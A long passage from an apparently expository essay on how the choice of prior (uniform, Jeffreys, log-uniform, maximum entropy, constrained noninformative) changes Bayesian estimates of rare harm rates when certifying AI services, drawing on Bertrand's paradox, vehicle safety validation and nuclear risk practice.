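An even spread over the rate puts 90% of the probability on rates above one harm per century. An even spread over the mean time between harms puts 90% on mean times longer than 100 million years. An even spread over the logarithm gives each factor of ten the same probability, and three of the eight factors of ten lie below the limit. The expected number of harms differs by a factor of more than two million between the top and bottom rows, although the assessor has the same evidence in each.

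Other descriptions are also reasonable. A regulator might ask how likely the service is to cause at least one harm within a certain period. If the assessor spreads belief evenly over that probability, the chance of meeting the limit is about 0.001% for a period of one year, 1% for 10,000 years and 63% for a million years. The assessor can therefore get any answer from 0.001% to almost 100% by changing the period.

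Jeffreys's rule gives the same answer whether the possibilities are described by the rate or by the mean time. But on this range, it is 0.3% if the testers observe the service for a fixed period and 37.5% if they wait for its first harm.

### Splitting "healthy" in two

The same thing happens with a short list of outcomes. In Williamson's medical example, the permitted range for the probability of illness was 0.1 to 0.4, and the value nearest an even division between "ill" and "healthy" was 0.4. Häggström points out that a healthy person may be susceptible to the disease or immune to it. An even division over "ill", "susceptible" and "immune" gives illness a probability of 1/3, which the rule now selects because it is within the permitted range. Dividing "healthy" into nine kinds would lower the value to 0.1, and distinguishing several degrees of illness would raise it again. Someone can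 get any value between 0.1 and 0.4 by refining the language suitably.

Häggström also shows that giving equal probability to every item on a very long list can amount to a strong opinion. His example is a black-and-white image with a million pixels on each side, where every possible image is equally probable. This treats each pixel as a separate toss of a fair coin, so the assessor is practically certain that the image will look uniformly grey. Even after seeing that three quarters of the image is pure black, the assessor still expects the last quarter to look grey.

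An assessor of AI systems could easily make this mistake. Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and the assessor treats every combination of sound and faulty components as equally probable. The assessor is then more than 99% sure that between 450 and 550 are faulty. If inspectors examine 750 and find no faults, the assessor still expects about 125 of the other 250 to be faulty.

### Is language a kind of evidence?

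Williamson accepts that maximum entropy depends on language and discusses a simple case. Someone who knows nothing about a book, and whose language has only the word "colourful", assigns a probability of 1/2 to the book being colourful. If the language instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may or may not apply, there are eight combinations. Only one of them has no colour, so the probability that the book has some colour is 7/8. By the same reasoning, an assessor with ten yes-or-no statements about separate kinds of harm would assign a probability of 99.9% to some harm occurring.

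To fix this, Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proposed in 1997 that a person who refines a language should keep the old word and add the fact that "colourful" means "red, blue or green". The added fact leaves the same eight combinations, only one of them without a colour, so maximum entropy gives 7/8, and Williamson is mistaken in saying that it still gives 1/2. A developer could therefore still change a certified figure by adding categories, even after stating how they relate to the old ones. Williamson accepts that the proposal doesn't help when two people start with different languages and neither has any evidence.

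No other rule would do better. Williamson cites a 1995 theorem by Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller about rules that ignore irrelevant information. The only such rule that never depends on the language permits every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. To produce a single number, a rule must go further than the evidence, and it therefore fails the invariance test in this form.

Williamson answers that we shouldn't want language independence, because a language contains knowledge about the world. If a community has dozens of words for snow, it probably sees a lot of snow, and someone predicting its weather would do better to spread belief over its words than over arbitrary ones. Häggström calls this argument feeble, because the world also affects people's dreams and prejudices, and nobody thinks those belong in the calculation.

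Williamson has a better example from physics, which he adapts from the philosopher Colin Howson. There are exactly two individuals, and we want the probability that at least one has a certain property. In a language that can't name them, there are three cases (neither, one or both) and the probability is 2/3. In a language with two names, there are eight cases and the probability is 3/4. Williamson suggests that the nameless language suits bosons, a class of particles that nobody can tell apart, while names suit the particles of classical physics. Here the choice of language does reflect knowledge, but we can trust that choice because physicists can test which way of counting is right for a given particle.

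A standards committee's list of harms is a weaker basis for dividing probability evenly. If the list has nineteen kinds of serious harm and one entry for safe operation, an even division gives harm a probability of 95%, unless other evidence excludes that value. The committee would have good reasons for such a list, since a cyberattack and a chemical release call for different responses, while safe operation needs only one entry. But its categories would reflect which events people need to tell apart, which may have little to do with how often those events happen. Members with a stake in the result could also argue for a finer or coarser list.

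Some committees might create a category only after seeing enough incident reports of that kind. The list would then contain some evidence about frequencies, but the incident counts would be much better evidence than the number of categories. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero, and any category for it comes from somebody's foresight or worry. Williamson himself says that work remains to make the knowledge in a language explicit and quantitative. A committee that did this work for its list could put the resulting evidence directly into the calculation instead of relying on the list to supply it.

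### Jaynes's straws

Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question has one right answer. In his version (*The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes 1973), someone tosses a long straw onto a circle. He agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, because people's intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. He proposed indifference between *problems* instead. Changing a circumstance that the question doesn't specify, such as the size of the circle, gives an equivalent problem, so the answer must stay the same. Mathematicians call a set of such changes a *transformation group*.

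The question doesn't say which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it is. Let R be the circle's radius and f(r) the probability density of the chord's midpoint at a distance r from the centre. Rotation means that f can't depend on direction. For size, Jaynes compares the circle with a smaller one inside it and requires the same form of distribution for both. This leaves only

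f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q is some positive number. The probability that the midpoint is within half a radius of the centre is then (1/2)^q, so this requirement still allows any answer between 0 and 1. It does exclude the distribution behind the answer 1/3, which doesn't have this form.

The requirement that the answer not depend on the circle's exact position determines the value of q. If the circle moves slightly to one side, the same straw can cross both the old circle and the new one, at different distances from their centres. Two observers, one for each circle, should use the same formula and assign the same probability to the same set of straws. They can do both only if q = 1, which makes the answer 1/2.

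Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes attributes the match to the tosser's lack of skill. Any other distribution of straws would look different if the circle were moved slightly, and a person who can't reliably hit the circle lacks the control to produce such differences reliably.

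### Darts and spinners

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries lead to Bertrand's other answers if the chord is selected differently. Suppose a person throws a dart and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart landed. When the circle moves, the dart stays in place and the chord changes, whereas Jaynes's straw stays in place and the midpoint changes. If the circle's position must make no difference, then q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

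Choosing the chord with a spinner gives a probability of 1/3. The experimenter spins a needle at the circle's centre to choose a point on the circumference, walks there, and spins again to choose the chord's direction. The circle can have any size or position, but the experimenter has to know where it is before starting, so symmetry under changes in size and position doesn't restrict the angles. The experimenter may face any way at each spin, and this symmetry makes both angles uniformly distributed. Drory also describes a practical experiment in which a pointed stick falls from the edge of the circle, and its results support 1/3.

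Drory concludes that Jaynes's argument already described what happens when people throw straws, so the straw experiment did not confirm an abstract argument about ignorance. The criticism is convincing because the darts and the spinner have the same symmetries on paper but give different answers in practice. Jaynes's method is still useful to someone who knows the procedure and wants to work out the distribution.

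### Does the paradox refute the principle?

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, sorts the attempted solutions into two strategies. One is to say that Bertrand's question is ambiguous and that each clearer version has its own answer. The other, which Jaynes follows, is to argue that the question has a unique answer as it stands. Shackel rejects both. The principle is supposed to turn equal ignorance into equal probabilities without further help, but Jaynes adds a particular way of making chords, which in Shackel's view replaces the original problem with a narrower one. Shackel therefore thinks the paradox still refutes the general principle. A 2024 book of the same title proposes a more general principle about evidence that would limit where indifference applies.

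In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) instead read the paradox as a proof that *labelling invariance* fails. This is roughly the requirement that renaming the possibilities should preserve the *Haar measure*, the distribution that a given group of symmetry operations leaves unchanged. On this reading, indifference over the rate and indifference over the mean time are two different models of the service. An assessor who correctly converts one model into the other's units still gets the same probability of meeting the limit. The probability changes only if the assessor starts again and spreads probability evenly over the new quantity.

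This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to report one number. The models in the harm table give probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.999, and the assessor still needs a reason to choose one model over the others.

Averaging over the models doesn't avoid the choice, because the average depends on which models the assessor lists. The mean of the three probabilities in the table is about 0.46. If the assessor also lists the logarithm of the mean time, which gives 0.375 again, the average falls to about 0.44. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) discusses a much more ambitious average, over all the possible ways of tossing a stick. Sassoli de Bianchi and Diederik Aerts had proposed it in 2014, and Shackel had objected that it depends on how someone weights the different ways of tossing. Sassoli de Bianchi proves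 that all weightings lead to an even spread as long as they treat parts of the range that have equal length alike.

Somebody has to decide which parts have equal length, and Shackel proves that no averaging can make that decision. If the range of some quantity is cut into equal cells, and swapping any two cells must make no difference, then every cell gets the same probability and the distribution is uniform. If the lower half of the range is then squeezed into the lowest quarter, and the rest is stretched to fill the space, the lowest quarter contains half the probability. A uniform distribution would give it only a quarter, so no distribution can stay the same under both kinds of change. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes this part of Shackel's case and says that size has to be defined by a physical model of whatever is random. For the chord, the model has to specify whether someone throws a stick,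 two pebbles onto the circumference or one pebble into the circle.

### A solution from Benford's law

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, try to supply the missing information from a general law of nature. Benford's law says that in many collections of real-world numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Parker and Jeynes connect it with the second law of thermodynamics and use it to choose one member of a family of maximum entropy distributions. They multiply the wine-to-water ratio by 3, so that it runs from 1 to 9, and give the result an exponential distribution, using Benford's law to set how steeply it falls. This gives a probability of 0.816 that the original ratio is at most 2.

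They say that the method gives the same solution for the ratio of water to wine, and report a median of 1.114 for both ratios. That can't be right for a single liquid, because if the median ratio of wine to water is 1.114, the median ratio of water to wine has to be 1/1.114, or about 0.90. The original question should have the same answer when reworded as the probability that the ratio of water to wine is at least 1/2, but applying their distribution to that ratio gives 0.869 instead of 0.816.

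The discrepancy is small because the amounts of wine and water differ by a factor of at most three. For harm rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹, their method gives a probability of meeting the limit of about 0.02% when applied to the rate and about 98% when applied to the mean time between harms.

In a report published by the journal, one referee of *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* recommended publication but noted that another law would have given another answer, and did not agree that the paradox is solved. An even spread over the logarithm of the ratio would have been a better candidate. It gives a probability of 0.815 whether the ratio is wine to water or water to wine, and a median of exactly 1. Parker and Jeynes consider that median but set it aside as less physically meaningful.

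### Does an AI harm rate have a symmetry?

Each row of the harm table matches a change that might leave an assessor's knowledge the same. An even spread over the rate matches adding a fixed amount to the rate, an even spread over its logarithm matches multiplying the rate by a fixed factor, and an even spread over the mean time matches adding a fixed number of years to that time. The best argument for any of these is Jaynes's comparison of two observers whose clocks run at different speeds, which supports multiplication and therefore an even spread over the logarithm. But an assessor of an AI service has at least three reasons not to rely on this argument.

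An assessor usually knows something about the time scale. Operators may need hours to notice a fault, and developers may replace a model every few months. These durations don't determine the harm rate, but they are facts about the service, so multiplying the rate by a million without changing them describes a different situation.

The argument also leaves open which rate it applies to. Suppose a service could cause a catastrophe in two unrelated ways. Two observers with different clocks would disagree about each separate rate as well as the total. If the assessor instead spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of each separate rate, using the same range and treating the two as independent, the probability that the total is below 10⁻⁶ falls from 37.5% to about 14%. With ten unrelated ways, the probability is less than 0.01%. Drory's objection to the chord argument applies here too, since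 the same symmetry gives different answers depending on how the assessor thinks the harm comes about.

Finally, Jaynes expected his answer to match real frequencies because nobody throwing straws has enough skill to produce a different pattern. AI developers, however, redesign and retest systems to bring the harm rate below a limit, and they may stop once they think they have succeeded. They are more like a skilled thrower aiming at the centre of the circle, for whom Jaynes made no prediction. Their efforts are a reason to expect lower rates, but how much lower depends on how good their tests are, which can't be deduced from symmetry.

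Jaynes couldn't see how to apply his method clearly to the wine and water problem, and suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the resulting symmetries. The same seems true of a harm rate when only its range is known.

We could settle the matter if we knew the process that produces the rate. The philosopher of science John Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that probabilities for dice are unambiguous because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Parker and Jeynes quote his more general remark that people can properly assign equal probabilities only if they know enough to identify the right way to divide the outcomes. For AI services, the nearest equivalent of such knowledge would be a record of harm rates across many comparable services.

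Such a record is possible for minor incidents. If the minor-incident rates of several hundred services were spread evenly over powers of ten, an assessor would have good evidence for using the logarithm for the next service's rate. Using it for catastrophes too would require a reason to think that their rates vary between services in the same way. A minor incident may need only one component to fail, but a catastrophe may need several safeguards to fail together, and the rates of such joint failures can have a very different spread.

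## Can failure-free operation correct the prior?

Many Bayesians would say that these disagreements about priors matter only at the start, and this is true when failures are common. As data accumulate, the likelihood outweighs the prior, and people who began with different priors end up with nearly the same posterior. For example, if a service has 50 minor faults in 100 system-years, the expected fault rate is 0.51 a year with a uniform prior on the rate and 0.505 with the Jeffreys prior.

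It is less true when there are no failures. In their work on underwater robots, Zhao and colleagues use priors that act like a stock of earlier experience, with *a* imaginary harms in *b* imaginary years. If the system then causes x harms in n real years, the expected harm rate is

(a + x) / (b + n).

The uniform prior corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and the Jeffreys prior to a = 1/2 and b = 0. If x is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. More failure-free years lower the estimate, but the uniform prior's estimate stays twice as large as the Jeffreys prior's, however long the record gets.

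### A hundred clean years

The running case, with 100 failure-free system-years and a limit of 10⁻⁶, already uses the Poisson model, so the likelihood is again e^(−100λ).

With a uniform prior on λ, the posterior density is 100e^(−100λ). The probability that the service meets the limit is

1 − e^(−100 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0001.

With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is proportional to λ^(−1/2)e^(−100λ), and the probability is

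erf(√(100 × 10⁻⁶)) = erf(0.01) ≈ 0.011,

where erf is the error function, which measures areas under the bell curve.

The third candidate is the log-uniform prior, proportional to 1/λ, with cutoffs at 10⁻¹² and 1. It gives equal weight to each of the 12 factors of ten between them, six of which meet the limit. The clean record makes rates well above 0.01 very improbable, which removes the equivalent of about 2.25 factors of ten. The probability of meeting the limit is therefore 6/9.75, or about 0.62. If the assessor raises the lower cutoff to 10⁻⁹, only three factors of ten meet the limit, and the probability is 3/6.75, or about 0.44.

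The table compares these results with the probabilities before the record. For the pre-record column only, the uniform and Jeffreys priors also stop at a rate of 1.

| Prior | Probability of meeting the limit, before | After 100 clean years | Expected harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Jeffreys | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.00045 |
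| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.00064 |

The record raises all four probabilities, but the highest is still about 6,000 times the lowest. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from how each prior spreads its weight over rates below about 0.01, which 100 failure-free years of data hardly help to distinguish.

The last column also shows that the answer depends on whether the regulator asks about the probability of meeting the limit or the expected harm rate. With the lower cutoff at 10⁻¹², the log-uniform prior gives the service a 62% probability of meeting the limit, yet its expected harm rate is about 450 times the limit. The other 38% of the probability includes some rates thousands of times above the limit, and these dominate the average.

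### When the answers agree

The next table follows the same calculations as the clean record grows.

| Failure-free system-years | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform from 10⁻¹² | Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.950 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

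After three million years of operation without a harm, every assessor is at least 95% confident that the service meets the limit. A service exactly at the limit would cause three harms on average in that time and have only a 5% chance of causing none. The fifty copies in the running case would need 60,000 years to build up such a record.

Even then, the assessors agree only about this limit. If the regulator makes it ten times stricter, the probability of meeting it after three million failure-free years is about 0.26 with the uniform prior, 0.56 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.93 with the log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹².

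Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a general result about how much data it takes to outweigh a prior. Their motivating example is a doctor comparing the risk of a rare, life-threatening complication from surgery with the risk from a new drug. If an event has probability p per trial, the expected number of events in n trials is np. For a wide class of priors, the posterior mean is probably close to p, in percentage terms, once np exceeds a constant that depends on the prior and the accuracy required, but not on p. They also show that no weaker condition on the amount of data is enough.

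This result is useful when one can wait for events to happen. By a rough calculation, an estimate within 10% of the truth, with 90% confidence, requires about 270 expected events. A service at the limit of 10⁻⁶ would take about 270 million system-years to produce that many, and each would be a catastrophe. In the running case, the expected number of events at the limit is 0.0001.

The result also does not apply to some priors. In one of the paper's examples, the prior density is proportional to e^(−1/p), which falls towards zero extremely fast as p gets small. After a million failure-free trials, the posterior still peaks at a probability of about one in a thousand. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the number of trials needed grows with the square of 1/p, so a probability of one in a million requires about a trillion trials.

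A single failure would resolve the disagreement much faster than more years without one. If the service in the running case had caused one catastrophe in its 100 years, the expected harm rate would be 0.02 with the uniform prior, 0.015 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.01 with the log-uniform prior. With the log-uniform prior cut off at 10⁻¹², the probability that the service meets the limit would fall from 0.62 to 0.0001. So data can correct an overoptimistic prior quickly, but only after a catastrophe of the kind the certificate is supposed to prevent.

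### Upper bounds with no failures

Many assessors report an upper bound on the harm rate instead of a probability of meeting a limit. After n failure-free system-years, the 95% upper bound is 3.0/n with the uniform prior and 1.92/n with the Jeffreys prior. In the running case, these bounds are 0.030 and 0.019, both far above the limit. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 million failure-free system-years with the uniform prior and 1.92 million with the Jeffreys prior.

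The first bound also has a non-Bayesian justification. The *rule of three* gives 3/n as an approximate 95% limit on an event's probability after n trials without the event. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to the exact one-sided classical limit. They find that, among common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with it.

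The Jeffreys bound's coverage can fall well below the stated 95%. It is about 86% when the true rate is 2/n, as in the earlier check at a true rate of 0.02, and about 85% for rates just above 1.92/n. For the Poisson model, the uniform bound's coverage is at least 95% at every true rate.

This is a good reason for a regulator to prefer the uniform prior here, even though the Jeffreys prior does better on this test when there are many failures. The Jeffreys coverage reaches 86% only because services that cause harm get higher bounds, and a regulator who requires a clean record would never license those services. Every service with a true rate of 2/n that passed would have a Jeffreys bound below that rate.

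### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace worked out the best-known estimate from an unbroken record when he considered whether the sun will rise tomorrow. With a uniform prior on the probability of success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n successes in a row is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the *rule of succession*. If we treat each system-year in the running case as a trial, the probability of harm next year under the rule is 1/102, or about 1%.

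The rule doesn't define a trial. With no record, it gives a probability of one half that the first trial will fail. The probability of harm in the first year is therefore 50% if a trial is a year, but almost 100% if a trial is a day, because the same prior then gives a 50% probability of harm on the first day alone. The table gives the probability of at least one harm in the next year.

| Harm-free record | Trial is a year | Trial is a day |
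|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1 year | 33% | 50% |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 years | 0.98% | 0.99% |

Here the data do correct the prior. The choice of trial makes little difference after ten years and almost none after 100. But both assessors converge on a figure about 10,000 times the limit, and someone using a different kind of prior, such as the log-uniform one, would still disagree with both.

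Like Williamson's rule, the uniform prior gives zero probability to the claim that a service will never cause harm. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) describes how Jeffreys tried to fix this by assigning half the prior probability to the claim that failures never happen and spreading the other half evenly over the possible failure rates. After n successes, the probability that failures never happen is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Laplace had obtained as the probability of success on the next trial alone.

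In the running case, this makes the service 99% likely never to cause a catastrophe. On the same evidence, the uniform prior alone gave only a 0.01% probability that the service meets the limit. Costa objects that the weight placed on perfection is arbitrary and that no data can supply it. This objection is especially strong for a complex AI service, because few people would give even odds that it has no catastrophic failure mode. The expected probability of harm next year would still be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

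### Which prior do statisticians recommend?

Researchers in other fields have compared priors for records with no events, and they disagree about which is best. In medicine, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate at 1.8%. Symmetric priors that statisticians call noninformative can give smaller upper bounds, some arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can regard such an analysis as objective.

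They recommend basing the prior on what doctors already know. If the prior puts the expected risk at the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the data lower the expected risk to 0.022% and the upper bound to 0.11%. This is sensible for contrast agents because the old agent has a measured reaction rate, but an assessor of catastrophic AI harm has no comparable figure.

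Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the false-positive rate was estimated with the rule of three, the probability that she had the disorder was less than 2%. With an expert prior, it was about 5%. The "conservative" bound therefore made a real illness look less likely. The same could happen with an AI monitor that has never raised a false alarm, if its operators used an upper bound on its false-alarm rate to judge its first warning.

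*Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023), a radiation physics paper, compares priors for a detector that has counted nothing. The 95% upper limits are 3.0 counts with a uniform prior, 1.9 with the Jeffreys prior and 1.5 with a maximum entropy prior. Semkow recommends the last, partly because it has the lowest bias and risk (average squared error).

That recommendation would be dangerous for a safety certificate. Semkow sets the mean of the maximum entropy prior to one event per measurement period, which makes the prior proportional to e^(−λt) for a measurement of length t. That is also the likelihood of a clean record, so the calculation in effect counts the record twice. The comparison of bias and risk also replaces the unknown true rate with its estimate from the data, which is zero, so it always favors the prior that gives the lowest rate.

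Tuyl and colleagues instead favour the uniform prior, which gives the highest of the three limits. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the argument to lists of several outcomes and finds an "overall objective" prior inadequate when some outcomes have never occurred. But the uniform prior has its own problem with long lists. After 1,000 safe tasks, with one safe outcome and 999 kinds of harm on the list, it gives a probability of harm of about 50%, even more than the Jeffreys prior's 33%.

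### How far must a car drive?

The choice between these priors affects how much test driving is needed to validate a vehicle's safety. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, look for ways to reduce that driving for assisted and automated vehicles. They start from an example in ISO 21448, an international standard covering hazards that can arise without any component failing. In the example, an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes for no reason, and it must do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

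If A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre, the required distance without an unnecessary braking is

−ln(α) / A,

where α is the largest acceptable chance that a system exceeding the rate will pass. For α = 5%, the distance is 3.0/A. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and wants 95% confidence has to drive exactly as far. With the Jeffreys prior, the requirement falls to 1.92/A, a saving of 36%.

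Betschinske and colleagues conclude that "the choice of Bayesian statistics alone does not justify a reduction". The Jeffreys prior requires less driving because it puts more weight near zero, but nothing the developer has learned about the brake supports that extra weight. They accept that real knowledge from earlier vehicles could justify a shorter test, but find no standard way to turn it into a prior without adding errors that nobody can measure. They also warn that small software changes can alter a vehicle's behaviour enough to make the earlier evidence unrepresentative.

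Until a standard method exists, they recommend the principle of indifference, which they take to mean the uniform prior on the rate. Their advice is sound, but the principle doesn't justify it, since someone could equally be indifferent over the average distance between events. A better argument for the uniform prior is that it gives the same distance as the classical test, and so controls how often a bad system passes.

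The study assesses ten possible ways of reducing test driving and finds substantial shortcomings or gaps in all of them. One of the more promising is to measure a common event that has to come before the rare one. For example, the software must wrongly predict a collision before the brake acts unnecessarily. If wrong predictions are much more frequent than unnecessary braking, testers can measure their rate sooner, then multiply it by the probability that a wrong prediction leads to braking to estimate the rate of unnecessary braking. AI developers could do something similar with near misses, but they would still need to know the probability that a near miss turns into a catastrophe, which may change with each version of the software.

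### Whose years count?

An AI company that ran a million copies of a system would accumulate three million system-years in three years. This would help with the shortage of data only if all those years were evidence about the same harm rate.

If the developer replaces the model every three months, each version gets 250,000 system-years. If every version has a clean record, the probability that the current one meets the limit is 0.22 with the uniform prior, 0.52 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.93 with the log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹². The assessors would agree if they could pool the records of all twelve versions, but pooling assumes that no update changed the harm rate.

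*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. It treats data from earlier versions as probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show that the old results still apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest a partial solution for vehicles. If the simple subsystem that can stop the car prevents most accidents and stays the same, the overall failure rate may remain roughly constant while the learned software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, since an update can also change which failures the subsystem has to catch. The argument is harder to make for a general-purpose AI service, which may have no equivalent of stopping the car.

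Discarding all the old evidence would also be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to count part of it. In the paper's example, a vehicle that has driven safely through the winter starts summer operation in the same city. The target failure probability is 10⁻³ per driving scenario. The assessor is 80% confident that the actual probability is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

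After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the target is 84.4% without any winter data and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence as much as roughly 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's beliefs about the two seasons limit how much winter data can show. This equivalence applies only to this example, in which the vehicle's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

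The harm rate of an AI service can also rise without any change to the model if people start using it differently. A record from answering customers' questions is weak evidence about the risk once the same model can run code or make payments. Attackers can raise the rate too, by looking for inputs that ordinary users never tried and repeating any that work.

Copies running at the same time also share their surroundings. Suppose a catastrophe requires some outside event, such as a particular kind of market crash, that happens about once a decade. There is a 74% chance that no such event occurs in three years of operation, whether the developer runs one copy or a million. Counting a million copies as three million independent system-years would badly overstate the range of conditions in which the service has operated.

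The Poisson model leaves out this kind of clustering, but a common alternative, the negative binomial model, allows it. If the expected number of harms is 3, the Poisson model gives a 5% chance of a clean record. A strongly clustered negative binomial model, with its shape parameter at 0.1, gives about 71%, so a clean record is much weaker evidence of a low rate. Semkow argues that the two models lead to the same posterior when the count is zero, but obtains this result by averaging over the unknown amount of clustering and cancelling infinite terms. For any fixed amount of clustering, the posteriors differ.

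Assessors also need to know what happened during the years they count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can allow a vehicle's planned action or intervene. If it brakes and nothing bad follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The calculation also covers only one *operational slice*, such as dry daytime city driving within a narrow speed range on one software version, which reduces the usable exposure. They find that records that give the number of failures but not their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

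## Default priors in nuclear, climate and AI risk estimates

When the data can't settle which prior is right, a profession can still agree on one, as Berger recommends. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades. Climate scientists have argued about their prior since 2005, and people who estimate risks from AI have mostly chosen their own. Important decisions in each field depend on the tail of a probability distribution, where a shared rule for choosing priors would help most.

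### Half a failure and a chosen mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) offers analysts the Jeffreys prior and a variation on it, the *constrained noninformative prior*. The handbook's lead author, the statistician Corwin Atwood, had proposed the variation in *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (1994), a report for the Commission. He argued there that a formal rule is useful in practice because people with various agendas will challenge a risk assessment, and a prior that contains nobody's opinion is the easiest to defend.

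The Jeffreys prior for a failure probability has a mean of one half, so it pulls estimates towards that value when data are scarce. Atwood calls it "ridiculous" to start by assuming that a standby safety system is out of service half the time.

Atwood's example is an emergency cooling system in boiling water reactors. The client wanted to know whether its reliability had changed between 1987 and 1993. The record for all seven years gave a failure probability of about 5.8%. But when Atwood analysed each year separately, with a Jeffreys prior for each of six ways the system could fail, the estimate for every year was higher than the overall figure. In 1993, the record contained only two unplanned demands, and the injection valve opened both times. With the Jeffreys prior, the valve's estimated failure probability for that year is 16.7%, although it failed only once in 59 demands over the whole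 period.

The constrained prior keeps the mean at a value θ₀ that the analyst considers realistic, and is otherwise as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. Its density is

c × e^(bθ) × √I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information and the constants b and c make the density add up to one with mean θ₀. This is Jaynes's maximum entropy solution with the Jeffreys prior as the base measure. It lowers the 1993 estimate for the valve to about 2.3%.

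Atwood took each mean from the pooled record, which included the year under study, so the calculation used some data twice. Atwood also says the prior should allow for uncertainty about the mean, but leaves that refinement out. The new results were attractive partly because they "could be shown to the customer without raising questions" about unreasonably large numbers. Checking for such numbers is sensible when there is a pooled record to compare the results with.

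For a harm rate λ with prior mean λ₀, the constrained prior has the same effect as half an imaginary harm in 1/(2λ₀) imaginary years. After x harms in t system-years, the expected harm rate is

(x + 1/2) / (t + 1/(2λ₀)).

The table applies this to the running case. The last column supposes instead that the service had caused one catastrophe in its 100 years.

| Prior mean λ₀ | Probability of meeting the limit | Expected harm rate | Expected harm rate after one catastrophe |
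|---|---|---|---|
| None (Jeffreys prior) | 1.1% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 10⁻² | 1.4% | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.0% | 0.000098 | 0.00029 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 68% | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

The constrained noninformative prior is poorly named, because it can almost rule out high rates. In the bottom row, it has a mean of 10⁻⁶ per year and gives a probability of only about 10⁻²³ to rates above 10⁻⁴. An assessor who used it and had just seen a catastrophe within 100 years would therefore still expect only three per million years.

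Reactor analysts can accept this because they seldom have to guess the mean. Plants test pumps and valves routinely, and analysts can pool data from many similar plants. Atwood's record contained 11 failures to start in 170 demands, not counting the injection valve. Analysts then combine the component failures in a model of the whole system, so they don't have to estimate the probability of a rare accident from a record with no accidents in it. If a default prior gave a silly answer for a valve, they would see it in the pooled record, as Atwood did. An assessor of a new AI service has no standard parts with known rates of contributing to a catastrophe.

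### The upper tail of climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity*, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It equals F/f, where F is the extra heating from the doubling, about 4 watts per square metre, and f is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. When f is small, a slight change in it makes a large difference to S. Much of the evidence bears more directly on f than on S, and a prior that looks neutral for S can be far from neutral for f.

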